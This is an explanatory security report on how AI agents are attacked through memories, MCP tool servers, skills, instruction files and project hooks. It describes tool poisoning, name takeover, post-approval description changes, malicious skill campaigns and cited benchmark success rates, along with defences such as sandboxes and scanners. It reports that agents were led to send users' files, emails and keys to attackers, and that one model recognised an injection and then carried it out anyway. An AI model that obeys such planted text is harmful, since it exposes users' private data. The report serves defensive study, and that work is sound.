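Outside text can reach this layer if the model has a tool for saving notes. A web page or document might contain a hidden instruction to save something, and if the model obeys, the saved text continues to affect later conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024. He planted a memory that made the Mac app send the user's messages and the assistant's replies to a server he controlled, and the app kept doing so in new conversations.

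OpenAI updated the app that September to block the route used to send data out. The update did not stop outside text from creating memories, so an attacker could still plant false information about a user or a standing instruction to give bad advice. To close that gap, the product could require the user's approval for each memory, show where it came from, and block any new memory just after the model has read outside text. Users would face more interruptions, and they can only judge a memory properly if the product shows them its full wording.

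### Change control

The bank should manage its system prompt as carefully as the rest of its software. The first step is to keep a version history that records each change, its author and the reason for it, so that staff can check the prompt's wording on any given day and restore an earlier version.

A second person should approve every change to a system prompt, and the release system should reject any change without that approval. A written policy is not enough if an employee can reach the live prompt another way, as xAI found in May 2025. An organisation may want an emergency route for urgent corrections, but using it should immediately alert someone else.

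Before release, the bank should test the complete text the model will receive, including anything other software adds. Checking only the prompt file could have missed xAI's July fault. Testers should ask for the fraud number in several wordings and languages. They should also ask ordinary questions unrelated to the edit, since the May edit to Grok showed up in answers about baseball and television.

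A staged roll-out limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. The number of conversations exposed to a bad prompt is

exposed = conversations per hour × share receiving the new prompt × hours live

If the bank handles 250 conversations an hour, a bad prompt that is live for 16 hours reaches 4,000 of them. Giving the new prompt to 5% of conversations first would cut that to 200. But a small trial also reveals less. If one customer in 50 asks about fraud, only about four of those 200 would hear the wrong number, and they might not realise it was wrong. The test before release, which includes a direct request for the number, would catch that fault more reliably than the trial.

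Logs should record which prompt produced each reply. Before calling the model, software can also calculate a hash of the system prompt and compare it with the hashes of approved versions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes, so parts that vary legitimately, such as the date or the customer's name, need separate handling. This check would catch an edit that bypassed review, as long as the intruder couldn't also edit the list of approved hashes. It would not have caught the February change to Grok, which went through review.

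Restoring the old text does not fully reverse a bad edit. Ongoing conversations still contain replies that the bad prompt produced, and the model may stay consistent with them. The bank should restart those conversations, delete any memories saved while the bad prompt was live, and use the logs to find customers who need a correction.

OpenAI scheduled its hosted prompt store to close on 30 November 2026, so developers who used it have had to move their prompts into application code. Most software teams already have version history and review for code, so the move may protect prompts better than before. It can also slow an urgent correction if changing a prompt now requires releasing the whole application. OpenAI set the same closing date for its testing platform, Evals, and pointed customers to another tool, Promptfoo. A team that moved its prompts but not its tests would have lost one of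 its checks.

### Publishing prompts and keeping secrets out of them

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders notice a bad instruction, compare versions and hold the company to what it says the product does. It also shows attackers the exact wording to work around and lets competitors copy it. The case for publishing is strong for a general chatbot that millions of people rely on for information. A bank has less to gain, and if its prompt lists the signs its assistant uses to recognise fraud, publishing it would help fraudsters.

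Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in July 2026, only Anthropic and xAI had made their system prompts public. Anthropic has published the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, but it leaves out the tool descriptions, which are the largest component of Claude's prompt by O'Reilly's count. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign its safety chapter to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but these reports go to regulators, not to the public.

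Even a complete, current prompt can't explain everything a model does. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output otherwise. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those methods too.

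A model can repeat any text it has read, so leaving a prompt unpublished doesn't keep it secret. The user who exposed the February edit did so by asking the model, and xAI says it deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected. Telling a model to keep text secret is unreliable. The model that reasoned that it must not reveal a code still included the code in its answer. Passwords and access keys therefore don't belong in a system prompt. When the bank's assistant needs a balance, the model should only request it, and the plugin's own code should supply the key.

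## How plugins and tool servers can take over an agent

Keeping an access key in a plugin's code hides the key from the model, but the plugin still adds text written by its author to the model's context. A hostile author can use that text to make an agent misuse its other tools, including tools from companies the user has good reason to trust.

### What happens in a tool call

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, an early form of this arrangement, in March 2023. A plugin's developer supplied a written description and a specification of the requests the plugin accepted, and ChatGPT used both to decide when to call it. OpenAI retired plugins in 2024, and that November Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one tool work with many AI products.

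In MCP, a tool server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and it runs a small client program for each server it connects to. A tool call has five steps:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its parameters, which are the values a call must supply.
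2. The host places the lists from all its servers in the model's context.
3. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool and writes a call with a value for each parameter.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool.
5. The result comes back as text, and the host adds it to the context. The model then answers the user or calls another tool.

If the bank's appointments plugin works this way, the outside company's text can influence the model when it picks a tool, fills in the booking form and reads the result. MCP does not limit a description's content or length.

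A server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. A hostile local server is already running code on the machine, so it may be able to read the user's files without tricking the model. The Model Context Protocol project says its software doesn't protect the client and a local server from each other. A remote server usually has no such access, so its owner has to get the agent to use the host's other tools.

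### Four ways to abuse a tool list

**Tool poisoning** means placing hostile instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. The security company Invariant Labs described it in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Its researchers built a tool that supposedly added two numbers, but its description included instructions to read private files and put their contents in an extra parameter. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed them. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box hid the stolen data. The attack relied on the user trusting a simplified view of the tool and on the host accepting the server's description as honest.

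**Interference between tools** happens when one tool's text changes how the model uses another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a hostile server with a calculator. Instructions in the calculator's description made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The email server was safe, but the host also accepted instructions about email from the calculator's developer. The agent didn't have to call the calculator, so the log might show only calls to the trusted email tool.

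**Name takeover** happens when a hostile server offers a tool with the same name as a trusted one. The host may then send the call, and the user's data, to the wrong server. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to hosts that don't keep each server's tool names separate or check where a tool came from. Unlike a poisoned tool description, which works only if the model follows it, name takeover can succeed even when the model chooses correctly from the list it has.

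**Change after approval** happens when a server offers a harmless tool description, waits for the user to approve it and then sends a different one. In a case that Invariant Labs disclosed, a tool that offered a daily fact later made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. The host treated the user's approval of the first description as covering every later one. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, cites a 2025 Elastic Security Labs finding that most MCP clients don't ask for approval again when a description changes. Pinning the reviewed version would expose the change.

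### How often models follow poisoned tools

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first large test of tool poisoning, from 45 real servers with 353 tools. In each of 1,348 cases, they added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an innocent request and recorded the call it wrote. The attack succeeded if that call used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

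Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini (2024). The most effective attacks were meant to change only a detail of the action the user chose, such as the recipient of an email. These worked 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks meant to make the model take a different action worked 36.7% of the time when the user asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else.

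Models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks were unsuccessful because the model ignored the hostile text. In 18.9% of failed attacks, however, the model tried to call the poisoned tool. The benchmark counts these cases as failures because the attack aimed to misuse a genuine tool, but they are still a concern for users.

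Wang, Gao and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, and suggested this was because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. The evidence on size is less consistent, since attacks worked less often on Qwen3-14B than on the smaller Qwen3-8B, with or without reasoning.

### The November 2026 study of agent frameworks

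*MCPTox* checked which calls models wrote, but not what happened when an agent ran them, and it used only one agent set-up. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) ran the calls and compared frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to connect models to tools. It tested 18 models with 45 attacks, using 11 frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

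Each test gave the agent a harmless task, a folder containing a planted secret, a trusted server with file and web tools, and a hostile server. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent sent a call that read the secret file, contained the secret or named the attacker's address, or if that address received a request. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid tests, or 22.9%. These are the rates for some of the models:

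| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The researchers confirmed that the secret reached the attacker's address in 255 tests, or 2.8% of the valid ones. This probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 other tests the agent called a tool on the hostile server that only recorded the call. A real attacker could have used anything the call contained.

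None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Eight of them, along with OpenAI's interface, had average attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The choice of framework still mattered for some models. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, varied by 36.5 percentage points across these nine set-ups.

Three frameworks had unusual rates for reasons unrelated to checking descriptions. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code. AG2 had the lowest, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked 250 tests before the model ran. Without those tests, its rate would have been 25% (123 of 492), about the same as most of the others. Rejecting duplicate names therefore stopped name takeover but gave no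 protection against other poisoned descriptions.

The results for name takeover also depend partly on how the researchers set up the tests. When two tools had the same name, five frameworks would have failed or dropped one of them, so Shaikh and Montaruli merged the tool lists themselves and kept the hostile version.

The biggest change from *MCPTox* is in refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 tests, citing the poisoned description. However, in 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

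The studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so the fall in the average success rate from 36.5% to 22.9% doesn't measure progress. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% on *MCPTox* but only 3.6% in the later study. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well models did the tasks without an attack, so some models may have low rates because they use tools poorly.

Comparisons within the later study are more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the same attacks much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. The attacks used published techniques that may have appeared in newer models' training, so those models' low attack success rates may not carry over to new attacks.

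The researchers also tested a scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as telling the model which one to use instead. Banning such references would prevent some interference between tools but also remove useful guidance.

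### Harmless servers that combine into an attack

An agent can be at risk even if none of its tool servers are malicious. An attacker can put instructions in a web page or email that one tool loads into the agent's context, and those instructions can make the agent use other tools to collect private data and send it out. The attacker needs no connection to any of the servers, unlike in *MCPTox*, where the hostile text comes from a tool's author.

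In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers for the ability to bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model and human reviewers identified 5,666 candidates from the tools' descriptions. The researchers then ran the tools and confirmed that 1,062 of them, on 370 servers (27.2% of the total), had at least one of these abilities. Only two servers offered all three.

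A server can be among the 27.2% without being malicious or badly made, because reading a file and sending an email are ordinary functions. The count may be too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or access keys that the researchers couldn't easily get.

The researchers tested whether the tools could work together in an attack by building ten chains from popular servers and trying each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution turned on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked combined tools for unrelated jobs, and the researchers think the model was less likely to use such tools together.

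They then tried one of the chains with several models in five host applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs. The test used only three wordings of the attack, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are immune. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks through poisoned tools succeeded 14.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model that resists instructions in web pages may still follow instructions in tool descriptions.

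In these chains, each server did the job the user trusted it to do. But the host let text from one tool trigger actions with another, and nobody had approved that combination. Willison warns against the same mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out.

The bank's assistant has this mixture with only two plugins. The account plugin returns private data along with payment references that strangers wrote, and the appointments plugin sends information to an outside company. A stranger would still need a way to read what that company receives. If the bank added a tool for sending email, the stranger could have the data sent straight to their own address.

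### Tools that change during a web session

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an AI agent visiting the page. An online shop, for example, could provide a checkout tool so that the agent doesn't have to find and click the right buttons. The list of tools can change while the agent is working. Many pages load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and a compromised script could add or replace tools.

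In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents did four tasks: saving a research article, sending a sales report, checking out a shopping basket and updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called a malicious tool and sent it data from the task.

| Attack | Average success rate | User's task completed |
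|---|---|---|
| Replacing a genuine tool | 94% | 18% |
| Registering a genuine tool's name first | 100% | 17% |
| Adding a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 81% |
| Hiding the misleading part in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combining a misleading description with control of the tool list | 61% | 85% |

Newer models were little better at resisting the first two attacks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, failed every time, and so did GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Better judgement helps little when the false tool is the only one available under that name. By contrast, no model ever called an extra tool with a neutral name and description.

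Misleading descriptions succeeded less often but may be harder for users to notice, because the agent usually also finished the user's task. Lee and colleagues point out that a more careful attacker could make a replaced tool return a normal-looking result too, so the low completion rates for tool-replacement attacks don't guarantee that users would notice them.

The website trusted an outside company's script to run on its page, and the agent treated every tool on the page as the website's own. The researchers tried two defences based on where each tool came from. One rejected a tool if a different source had already registered its name, and the other limited the data that outside companies' tools could receive. In their tests, each defence cut successful data theft to 0% for the attacks it targeted, although the agent still called the targeted tool in most attempts.

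These results come from a software stand-in for WebMCP, not Chrome's own version, and the researchers simulated the defences outside the browser. A real browser might handle tool registration differently. The experiments do show that a host can block a leak even when it can't stop the model from being fooled.

### The OpenCode sign-in flaw

A hostile server can also exploit an ordinary programming mistake without influencing the model. In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security disclosed such a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) reports that the flaw affected OpenCode on Windows, including in the Linux environment that runs inside Windows, and let a malicious server execute code when a developer started signing in to it.

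The remote server supplied a web address for the sign-in. OpenCode used other software that passed the address to PowerShell, a Windows program for running commands, without quoting it properly. PowerShell could then run part of the address as a command, which let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. A year earlier, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) had reported sign-in flaws with a similar effect in other coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

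Pillar reported the OpenCode flaw privately at the end of August. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Pillar said that Anomaly had published no security advisory and that the flaw had no entry in the standard public catalogue. Automated scanners therefore wouldn't warn people still using an affected version.

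Anomaly told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning that it did not aim to protect users against them. A copy of OpenCode's security policy likewise places external servers that users configure outside its "trust boundary". This position is reasonable for a local server, because the user has already chosen to run its code. It is much weaker for a remote server, because a developer who signs in to one has agreed to exchange data with it, not to let it run commands on their machine. Web browsers have to protect users from hostile sites for the same reason.

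Other software makers have also put the responsibility elsewhere. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about the handling of tools to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes one of the frameworks, said its library was supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said the documentation for AutoGen, its framework, already described MCP servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack, another framework, expected users to vet outside servers, though it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

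These answers have some merit, since a library can't know which servers its users trust. But they leave the deployer to vet the servers, and it may assume someone else has already done so. A listing in an official directory doesn't guarantee that a server is secure. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server.

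## Skills, instruction files and automatic commands in coding agents

The OpenCode flaw depended on a developer signing in to a hostile server. Other attacks on coding agents only require a developer to open a malicious project, because the agent may load text and run commands from the project's files before the developer types anything.

### What loads at start-up

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works in a folder of source code, where it can read and edit files and run commands with the developer's own permissions. When it starts, it typically loads four kinds of material:

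| What loads | What it contains | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Standing instructions for work on the project | The model |
| Skills | At first, only each skill's name and description | The model |
| Settings | Options such as which tool servers to start | The agent program |
| Lifecycle hooks | Commands to run at set moments, such as start-up or after each edit | The agent program |

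An instruction file works like a system prompt for one project. Anyone who can edit the project can rewrite the file, and so can an agent following a hostile skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an edit by the agent would change its behaviour even in later sessions that never use the skill.

Developers use lifecycle hooks for steps that must happen every time, such as formatting code or blocking changes to important files. The program runs the command itself, so the model can't skip it. Claude Code can read hooks and other settings from a file inside the project, so everyone on a team who copies the project gets the same set-up. Anyone who copies a stranger's project also gets the stranger's settings, including any hooks.

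### How a model chooses and reads a skill

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products now use it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The only required file in a skill's folder is SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language.

Li, Wu and colleagues give the example of a skill called pdf-processing, described as extracting text and tables from PDF files. Suppose a developer at the bank has installed it and asks a coding agent to turn a PDF of branch opening hours into a table.

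1. At start-up, the agent program has already put the name and description of every installed skill into the model's system prompt. The full instructions are still on disk.
2. The model compares the request with the descriptions. The request mentions a PDF, so the model opens the skill's SKILL.md file, and the full text enters its context.
3. The text contains an instruction to run a script from the skill's folder on the PDF. The model runs the script and receives the output, but never reads the script's code.

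In the second step, the model uses a skill's name and description to judge whether the skill is relevant to the request. The skill's author writes both, so a hostile author can word the description to match the requests they most want to hijack. The system does not check that the skill's instructions match its description.

The instructions in the example let the agent read PDFs in the current folder, but they are only text and don't stop it from reading anything else. The user approves the actions that the skill declares, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do. The format includes an optional field for listing the tools a skill may use, but doesn't require programs to enforce it. Claude Code applies the field, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it. A single approval also covers every later session, even if the author changes the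 skill's text.

The instruction hierarchy gives little protection against malicious skills, because skills are supposed to contain instructions, and these have much the same standing as the system prompt. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page, which is supposed to provide information, but with a skill it has to judge whether each instruction serves the user. Li, Wu and colleagues report that models differ in how they respond to the same attack.

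### Commands that run without the model

A hostile project can cause harm without influencing the model's output if the agent program runs a command from the project's settings. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws of this kind that their team at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code.

They reported the first, which involved lifecycle hooks, in July 2025. When they opened a test project, Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder, and the wording suggested it would ask again before running anything. They agreed, and a hook in the project immediately opened the calculator. An attacker could have used the hook to run any command. Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, describes the fix in version 1.0.87 as a clearer warning. After the fix, a user who trusted a hostile folder could still set off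 its hooks.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a command run before the user had agreed to it. A project can list tool servers for Claude Code to start, and starting a server on the user's machine means running a command. Claude Code was supposed to ask for approval first, but the project's own settings could mark its servers as already approved. In the researchers' test, the command opened the calculator while the trust prompt was still waiting for an answer.

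Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), attributes the flaw to a bug in the trust dialog and says the attack only works if someone starts Claude Code in an untrusted folder. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), lists the flaw as fixed in version 1.0.111 and listed no known exploitation when it was published on 3 October. Since the fix, a project's servers can't start without the user's approval, whatever the project's settings contain.

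The third flaw exposed the user's access key for Anthropic's service. A project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code began sending them, with the key attached, before the user had answered the trust question. An attacker with the key could also gain access to files shared by the user's whole team. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by holding back all requests until the user agrees.

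A better-trained model would not have prevented any of these attacks, because the model had no part in the decision. All three fixes still depend on a person judging a folder they may not have read. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that developers tend to see settings files as harmless background information and review them less carefully than code.

### Skills that persuade the model

A malicious skill usually relies on the model to carry out its instructions. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 157 malicious skills and labelled 632 harmful features in them. One skill, presented as a calculator, gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Another, for handling email, secretly copied every message to the attacker.

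The researchers found 84.2% of the harmful features in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. These figures describe where the features were, not how they worked. A line in SKILL.md that directs the agent to download and run a program counts towards the 84.2%, although the program does the damage. When they sorted the features by technique, about a third involved manipulating the model's instructions or using the model to leak data.

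Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to use the agent mainly to run outside code. The researchers found that 110 of the 157 skills contained instructions or code to download and run such code, but no attempt to override the agent's existing instructions. Another 16 contained an attempt to override instructions but nothing to run outside code, and 8 contained both.

### How many skills are malicious

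Liu and colleagues found the 157 malicious skills by searching 98,380 skills, which they collected in January 2026 from two registries that index public projects on GitHub. They scanned the code and text for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the text, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected. A single actor, who impersonated well-known brands, made 85 of the 157 (54.1%).

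This rate is a minimum. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same share holds for all the rejected candidates, they missed about 78 attacks, which would raise the rate to 0.24%. The true rate could be even higher, because 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that did not activate within the 60-second test.

Security companies have published very different figures for how common malicious skills are. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that an audit of ClawHub, the community marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. *Technical Report* (2026), by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, confirmed 76 among 3,984 skills from ClawHub. ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) covers nearly 900,000 skills from several popular repositories, of which ESET blocked just over 3,000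 as malicious.

| Count | Source of skills | Date in 2026 | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two indexes of GitHub projects | January | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub | Early February | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | Early February | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub | 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
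| ESET | Popular repositories | March to May | Over 3,000 of nearly 900,000 | About 0.3% |

The choice of registry affects the measured share of malicious skills most when one attacker has flooded the registry with copies. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to a single campaign. The other six make up only about 0.2% of the marketplace, close to the rate that Liu and colleagues found elsewhere, so Koi's 11.9% figure mostly reflects how many near-identical skills one group uploaded.

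The rate of malicious skills can also fall while their number rises. ESET's count grew from about 600 to over 3,000 in three months, but the number of skills it scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the rate fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Some of that fall may come from ESET scanning different repositories, so the lower rate doesn't show that the marketplaces became safer.

Definitions explain much of the remaining difference. On ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed by hand that 1.9% of skills were malicious, but their scanner found at least one critical problem in 13.4%, and they didn't have time to review everything it flagged. ESET's malicious category includes tools for simulating attacks, which legitimate security testers also use, and a video skill whose authors could later have changed its instructions to steal the user's access key. Liu and colleagues confirmed a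 skill as malicious only if they saw evidence of deliberate abuse, and excluded ordinary security-testing tools.

Koi, Snyk and ESET sell security products, so they benefit when the threat looks large. The lead author of the 98,380-skill study also works for a security company, though most of the co-authors are at universities. Outsiders can check some of this work, because Koi named all 341 skills from its first audit and Liu and colleagues released their dataset. The registries also removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of the researchers' report, which suggests their operators mostly agreed with the findings.

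A user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on which skills they choose, so none of these rates measures it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh. But popularity isn't a reliable sign of safety, because they also saw malicious skills with many downloads on ClawHub, and attackers can inflate those counts.

### The ClawHub and skills.sh campaigns

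The main ClawHub campaign offered skills for popular tasks such as tracking cryptocurrency wallets and summarising YouTube videos. Their professional-looking documentation told users to first install an extra program, which stole passwords and other private data. By mid-February, the campaign had spread to every category on the marketplace, and the malicious skills Koi found included fake security scanners.

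TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how attackers used skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel, in July 2026. They copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until these had built up downloads. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to collect passwords and access keys and send them out.

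Zenity Labs, which uncovered the campaign, counted more than 1.7 million installations of one family of skills. This figure does not measure the number of victims, because one automated build machine can install the same skill many times. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the targets included such machines as well as developers' computers. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, but people who had already installed them had to delete their copies themselves.

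### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed a tampered copy of the extension that adds Claude Code to an editor. The tampered copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to a Cursor statement reported in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

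Phorion, a Mac security company, found that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so the attack didn't involve the model. According to Phorion's account in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, tried to open a connection for the attacker to use, and set itself to start again after a reboot. It also sent out details of the machine, including the names of up to 40 stored values that looked like passwords or access keys, but not the values themselves. The names would have shown the attacker which machines were most worth returning to.

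The remote access failed on most machines. Turning on the login service required administrator rights that the extension usually lacked, and a faulty check often skipped that step on Macs. A Mac was still exposed if remote login was already on or if its owner turned it on later.

Checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because the malicious extension was an altered version of Anthropic's real Claude Code extension and used its usual identifier. According to Microsoft's analysis, summarised in Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that nobody had breached its own systems. Phorion had reported finding the copy on Open VSX, a separate marketplace that supplies several editors, but according to Cursor's notice it was in Cursor's own marketplace.

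Cursor removed the extension, shut down the marketplace while it checked the other extensions, replaced its access keys and rebuilt the service. The malware's restart scripts were outside the extension, so the malware could survive the extension's removal. Cursor therefore advised users to disconnect affected machines, clean or rebuild them, and change every password and key stored there.

### Harmful instructions and harmful code

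Ox Security, another security vendor, compared harmful instructions with harmful code in data from July to October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it analysed 542,207 components from four sources: skills, MCP servers and two large collections of ordinary software packages, npm and PyPI. These are the shares of the skills and servers it flagged as suspicious:

| Flagged components | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Code that runs on installation or loading |
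|---|---|---|
| Skills | 26% | 0% |
| MCP servers | 22% | 16% |

The 0% covers only code that runs when someone installs or loads a component. It can miss harmful code in skills, because a skill can be just a folder of text and scripts that does nothing until an agent uses it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code in all of the skills they confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91% of them. They suggest that the injected text prepares the agent to run code that a person would normally reject.

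Some attacks need no malicious code, because a coding agent can often use its existing permissions to follow an instruction to send data out. Ox found such instructions in 44% of the flagged skills.

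## Checking and containing plugins and skills

Reviewers have to read a skill's instructions as well as its code, because a skill with no malicious code can still tell an agent to send data out. The instructions and code can both change after the review, so a deployer also needs to control updates and limit what the skill can do while it is running.

### Reading a skill before installation

A static scanner reads a skill's files without running them. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, surveyed nine scanners, five of which used only fixed rules. The simplest rules search for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program or the location of a stored access key. Other scanners analyse the code's structure. One works out what a skill's code can do and flags anything beyond the permissions the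 skill declares.

A sixth scanner gives a language model the readable files and a list of threats, and asks for a verdict. The other three combine rules with a model. A model can recognise a harmful request in ordinary English even if it matches no pattern. But an attacker who writes the text under review can word it to influence the verdict.

Ji and colleagues repackaged malicious skills and tested them against eight scanners. The skills passed each scanner in more than 90% of trials. The researchers still consider scanners useful as a first filter that needs few resources, because many attackers don't disguise their skills.

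### Running a skill in a sandbox

The same team built SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by what it does. It runs the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the skill can't harm a real machine, and watches for theft or tampering. The test has four parts:

1. An ordinary coding agent uses the skill inside the sandbox. If the skill creates new instruction files as it runs, the agent follows those too.
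2. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as one that holds access keys, the sandbox returns a unique marker in place of the contents.
3. A monitor records system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. If a program reads marked data, the monitor marks every file that the program writes afterwards.
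4. Two rules decide the verdict. Marked data must not reach an outside address that isn't on an approved list. The skill also must not write outside approved folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

The third part lets the monitor follow data through programs it can't interpret. If a script reads a key and compresses it, the compressed file looks nothing like the key, but the monitor still marks the file because a marked program wrote it.

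Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with a scanner from the company Cisco and with an agent that simply read each skill and gave an opinion. These are the results for skills in their original form:

| Method | Synthetic attacks caught | Real malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Agent reading the skill | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |
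| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |

The scanner did better than the sandbox, SkillDetonate, on undisguised real skills, but disguises barely affect SkillDetonate. Across original and repackaged versions, it caught 96.7% of the synthetic attacks and 87.3% of the real ones, with a false positive rate of 2%. A marketplace therefore has good reason to use both.

Tracking the data mainly prevents false alarms. With tracking off, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the synthetic attacks but flagged 16% of harmless skills. Many harmless skills open a sensitive file or connect to the internet, and only tracking shows whether the skill sent the file's contents over that connection.

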